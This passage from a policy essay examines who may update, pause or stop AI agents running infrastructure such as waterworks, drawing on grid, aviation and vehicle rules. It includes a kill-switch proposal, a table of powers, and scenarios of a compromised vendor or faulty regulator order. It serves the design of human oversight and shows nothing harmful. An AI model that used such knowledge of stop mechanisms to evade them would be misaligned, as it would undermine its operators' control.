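Vendors can supply software patches, but operators decide when to install them. For the more important control systems, NERC's cyber security standards require the company that runs the equipment to authorise changes to its approved configuration. For the most critical systems, the company must also test changes before they go live, where that is technically feasible. It must check for new security patches at least every 35 days, and then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way. It must also be able to detect and cut off a vendor's remote connection.

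The Texas winter storm of February 2021 tested the coordinator's side of this arrangement. The grid operator ERCOT, which is also the reliability coordinator for most of the state, ordered local companies to cut demand, eventually by 20,000 megawatts. The grid had come within minutes of a much larger collapse, so there was no time to negotiate. ERCOT set the amount and the companies chose which districts to disconnect. Some of them cut power to gas facilities that supplied the power stations, because most of those facilities weren't on the lists of customers to protect. The order was probably right, but somebody should have identified those facilities for the companies beforehand.

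The grid arrangement has two features worth copying for AI agents. Orders describe a physical result, such as a reduction in load, and leave the method to people at the site. An operator can also object that compliance would be dangerous, but must do so immediately. The coordinator is harder to copy, because no water regulator monitors the AI agents at 2,000 waterworks the way ERCOT's staff, who work around the clock, monitor the Texas grid. A regulator that could order a fleet-wide stop would need staff on call at night and a tested way to reach every plant.

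### Public orders with an end date

Perez's proposal starts from the six sites where someone can interrupt an agent, from the model's output to the power supply. The law would require whoever controls each site to remain able to stop the agent there, and to do so when ordered. Before deployment, a single interruption plan would bind every company whose help would be needed to stop the agent.

A public agency could then order cloud companies, model hosts and similar firms to interrupt a particular activity where that was necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to:

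- identify the activity and limit the disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary;
- state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met.

Anyone affected could ask for a speedy review. That would presumably include the water utility, which has no such right under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

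The rest of the proposal assumes that some stops will fail or do harm. Utilities, hospitals and banks would have to maintain a minimum level of service during an AI interruption, set by rules for each sector. Equipment under an agent's control would have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present could use without a password. For some actions, the law would require a delay between the agent's instruction and its irreversible effect, so that a person could step in.

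These measures are sensible, and the minimum-service duty may be the most valuable because it would give the utility a legal reason to maintain its fallback. The full plan could be expensive, though, because a small integrator might need agreements with a model vendor, two cloud companies and every utility it serves, and the large companies would have little reason to negotiate. A standard plan for each sector would help.

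Perez also discusses proposals for chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Such chips might suit a laboratory testing a dangerous model. At a waterworks, a missed renewal could shut down an agent that was working properly, much as Deye's automatic check disabled its customers' inverters.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) say in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may trigger a kill switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. Perez's conditions on public orders address part of each question. But "serious and imminent harm" is still a vague threshold, and a rough calculation suggests that the right threshold depends heavily on the fallback.

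Suppose a regulator suspects a fault in the agent at 2,000 waterworks and considers a stop of 72 hours, which would put the plants on their simple controllers for 6,000 plant-days. A working agent makes one serious dosing error in 20,000 plant-days, and the simple controller makes one in 10,000. If the suspected fault is real, the agent will cause ten serious errors over the three days. Let *p* be the chance that it is real. The expected number of serious errors is then:

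- 0.6 if the regulator stops the agent;
- 10 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − *p*) if it lets the agent run.

Stopping is better when *p* is above about 3 per cent, so a fairly weak suspicion would be enough. If the fallbacks have decayed and make one serious error in 1,000 plant-days, a stop would lead to six errors, and the regulator should act only if *p* is above 59 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a regulator needs to know the condition of the fallbacks before an emergency to tell whether a warning justifies an order.

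### An allocation for the water utility

The following table divides the powers over the utility's agent. "Order" means the right to require the action, and the time limits are examples.

| Decision | Who may propose | Who may veto | Who may order | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | Integrator or model vendor | Utility | Nobody | Utility |
| Urgent security fix | Integrator, model vendor or regulator | Utility, if it runs on the fallback until it accepts the fix | Regulator | Utility |
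| New capability | Utility or integrator | Utility or regulator | Nobody | Integrator builds it, utility switches it on |
| Local pause | Anyone | Nobody | Shift supervisor or regulator | Utility |
| Fleet-wide stop | Any utility, vendor or regulator | Nobody, but a utility without a safe fallback may delay | Regulator for 72 hours, renewable; integrator or model vendor for 24 hours, once | Each utility |
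| Restart | Utility | Whoever ordered the stop, until the order ends | Nobody | Utility, in stages |

The row for urgent fixes follows the aviation rule. Nobody can install software in the plant without the utility's consent, but the regulator can forbid the utility to run the agent without the fix. A utility that distrusts a fix can switch to the simple controller while testing it, as an airline can ground a jet. The utility also has a reason to test quickly, because it loses the agent's savings while the agent is off.

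The utility can approve routine updates under a change plan already agreed with its regulator. New capabilities need the regulator's consent because they can increase the harm the agent can do. The utility can block updates to a hosted model only if the vendor offers version pinning. A utility that can't get pinning should probably use the agent only for advice.

A vendor should be able to order a fleet-wide stop because it may see a pattern first. It should have to tell the regulator at once, and it should not be able to renew the stop alone. A utility without a safe fallback should be allowed to delay compliance, as a power company may under NERC's rules, but it should have to say so immediately and explain what it needs. The regulator may then decide that running a doubtful agent for a few more hours is safer than running without one.

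The regulator in the table is the drinking water authority. An agency that specialises in AI may understand the model better but is less likely to know which plants can operate without it. If both agencies could order a stop, the law would need to put one in charge. Perez notes that a presidential order of June 2026 gave AI security tasks to five senior US officials without naming a lead, and that none of the five was involved when the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models a week later.

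### When the vendor is the problem

If an intruder takes over the integrator's update servers and signing keys, the division of powers in the table still prevents them from installing anything without the utility's approval. The utility might well approve a malicious update, as SolarWinds' customers did, and the independent dose limiter would then be the last defence.

The intruder would probably present the update as an urgent security fix, since urgency shortens the tests. The utility should confirm any urgent fix with the regulator through a separate channel, such as a telephone number it already has. An intruder could also order a false fleet-wide stop during a storm. That would be disruptive, but it would end within a day, and well-prepared utilities would run on their simple controllers until then. If the regulator confirms the breach, it can tell every utility to disconnect the integrator,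 which each can do without the integrator's help.

A vendor in dispute with its customer is harder to deal with, because it may be acting within its legal rights. The utility might withhold payment over poor service, or the model vendor might decide that the utility is breaking its terms of use. Under the rules in the table, a vendor may stop the agent only because of danger, and the contract should state that an unpaid bill is not grounds for stopping it. The contract should also require several months' notice before the vendor ends the service, with security fixes until the last day. A vendor that believes its customer is using the agent dangerously can take its evidence to the regulator.

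With a hosted model, the vendor could still break the contract and cut the utility off. A court might award damages a year later, but the utility would still have to dose chlorine that evening, so the allocation of authority depends on its fallback. For the integrator's own code, the utility can arrange escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy and hands it over if the integrator fails or withdraws support. Model vendors are unlikely to agree to that for their weights. If the vendor wants to leave, the utility should try to get at least 180 days to replace the model, the same period the Pentagon gave itself to replace Anthropic's products.

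### When the operator or the regulator is the problem

The table works worst for a utility with nobody who can judge an update, because it will approve everything or nothing. Giving its veto to the integrator would be convenient but would remove the only independent check. Small airlines can hire approved maintenance organisations to do work they can't do themselves, which is a better solution. Similarly, a group of 50 small utilities could pay one team to test their updates, or they could rely on the tests of a larger neighbour with similar equipment and water.

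Even with shared testing, somebody on site has to be able to notice a problem at any hour and shut the agent down. The regulator could require a utility to pass a drill before using the agent at all. A utility that can't run its plant for a week without the agent shouldn't be allowed to give it control. Some towns would then have to do without the savings, but a reliable water supply seems worth that. Conventional controllers will serve many of them well enough.

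A regulator might order a fleet-wide stop on bad evidence. Under the 72-hour limit, it would have to justify the order again while the facts are fresh. The June order against Anthropic, by contrast, had no published end date. Utilities should be able to see the evidence for an order and challenge the order directly, since a vendor may prefer not to quarrel with the government.

The regulator might instead order a faulty fix. The utilities' right to switch to the fallback while they test the fix would limit the damage, as would a staged deadline that has a few volunteer plants go first. Even a competent regulator will get details wrong. EASA revised its A320 order in July 2026, after a two-week public consultation in April, to clarify which computers were faulty and to allow other replacements. The FAA's order was in force while the agency was still inviting comments. In an emergency, it is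 reasonable to act first, provided that somebody corrects the order later.

The regulator may also err by doing nothing. Any utility can still pause its own agent, and a vendor can stop the fleet for a day. After that, utilities that haven't found the fault themselves may switch the agent back on. The table includes no good remedy for a regulator that ignores a real danger for weeks, apart from the deadline Perez proposes for responding to an operator's evidence.

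Colgan and colleagues criticise other proposals for neglecting how to carry out a stop. The same criticism applies to the table wherever the utility hasn't installed a dose limiter or practised a handover.

### What carries over from cars

Several parts of the vehicle rules would work well for AI agents in infrastructure. An integrator should answer to the regulator for its whole agent, as a carmaker does for its car, although it will need the model vendor's help. Like a carmaker, it should also have to keep update records and keep fixing security problems after the sale. The authorities should be able to block some changes and compel repairs, as they can with cars.

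The main flaw in this division is that the operator gets hardly any say over updates. That is tolerable for cars, because cars of the same model are nearly identical and the maker can test updates in advance on typical roads. Waterworks differ in their rivers, pumps and staff, so an update that passes the vendor's tests still needs testing at the plant, which the vendor can't do alone.

Letting the maker decide whether a change needs approval is also harder to justify for an LLM, because changes to an LLM are hard to trace. It would be safer to base the decision on what the agent is permitted to do at the plant, because both the utility and the regulator can check those permissions.

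Many people can safely have some power to stop a driverless car, because it can usually pull over. At a waterworks, just as many people can have access to a local stop once there is a fallback. A remote stop needs more care, because the person who sends it can't see whether the fallback is working.

The division of authority used for vehicles may be close to right for some infrastructure. The owner of a home solar inverter can't test an update and will probably never read the notice about it. Thousands of these inverters are identical, and a fault in all of them at once could disturb the grid. The maker should install most repairs automatically, as carmakers could for cars, while a grid authority limits how many inverters may change or switch off in the same hour. Operators should have the larger role where they must understand a particular plant and have people on site who can run it.
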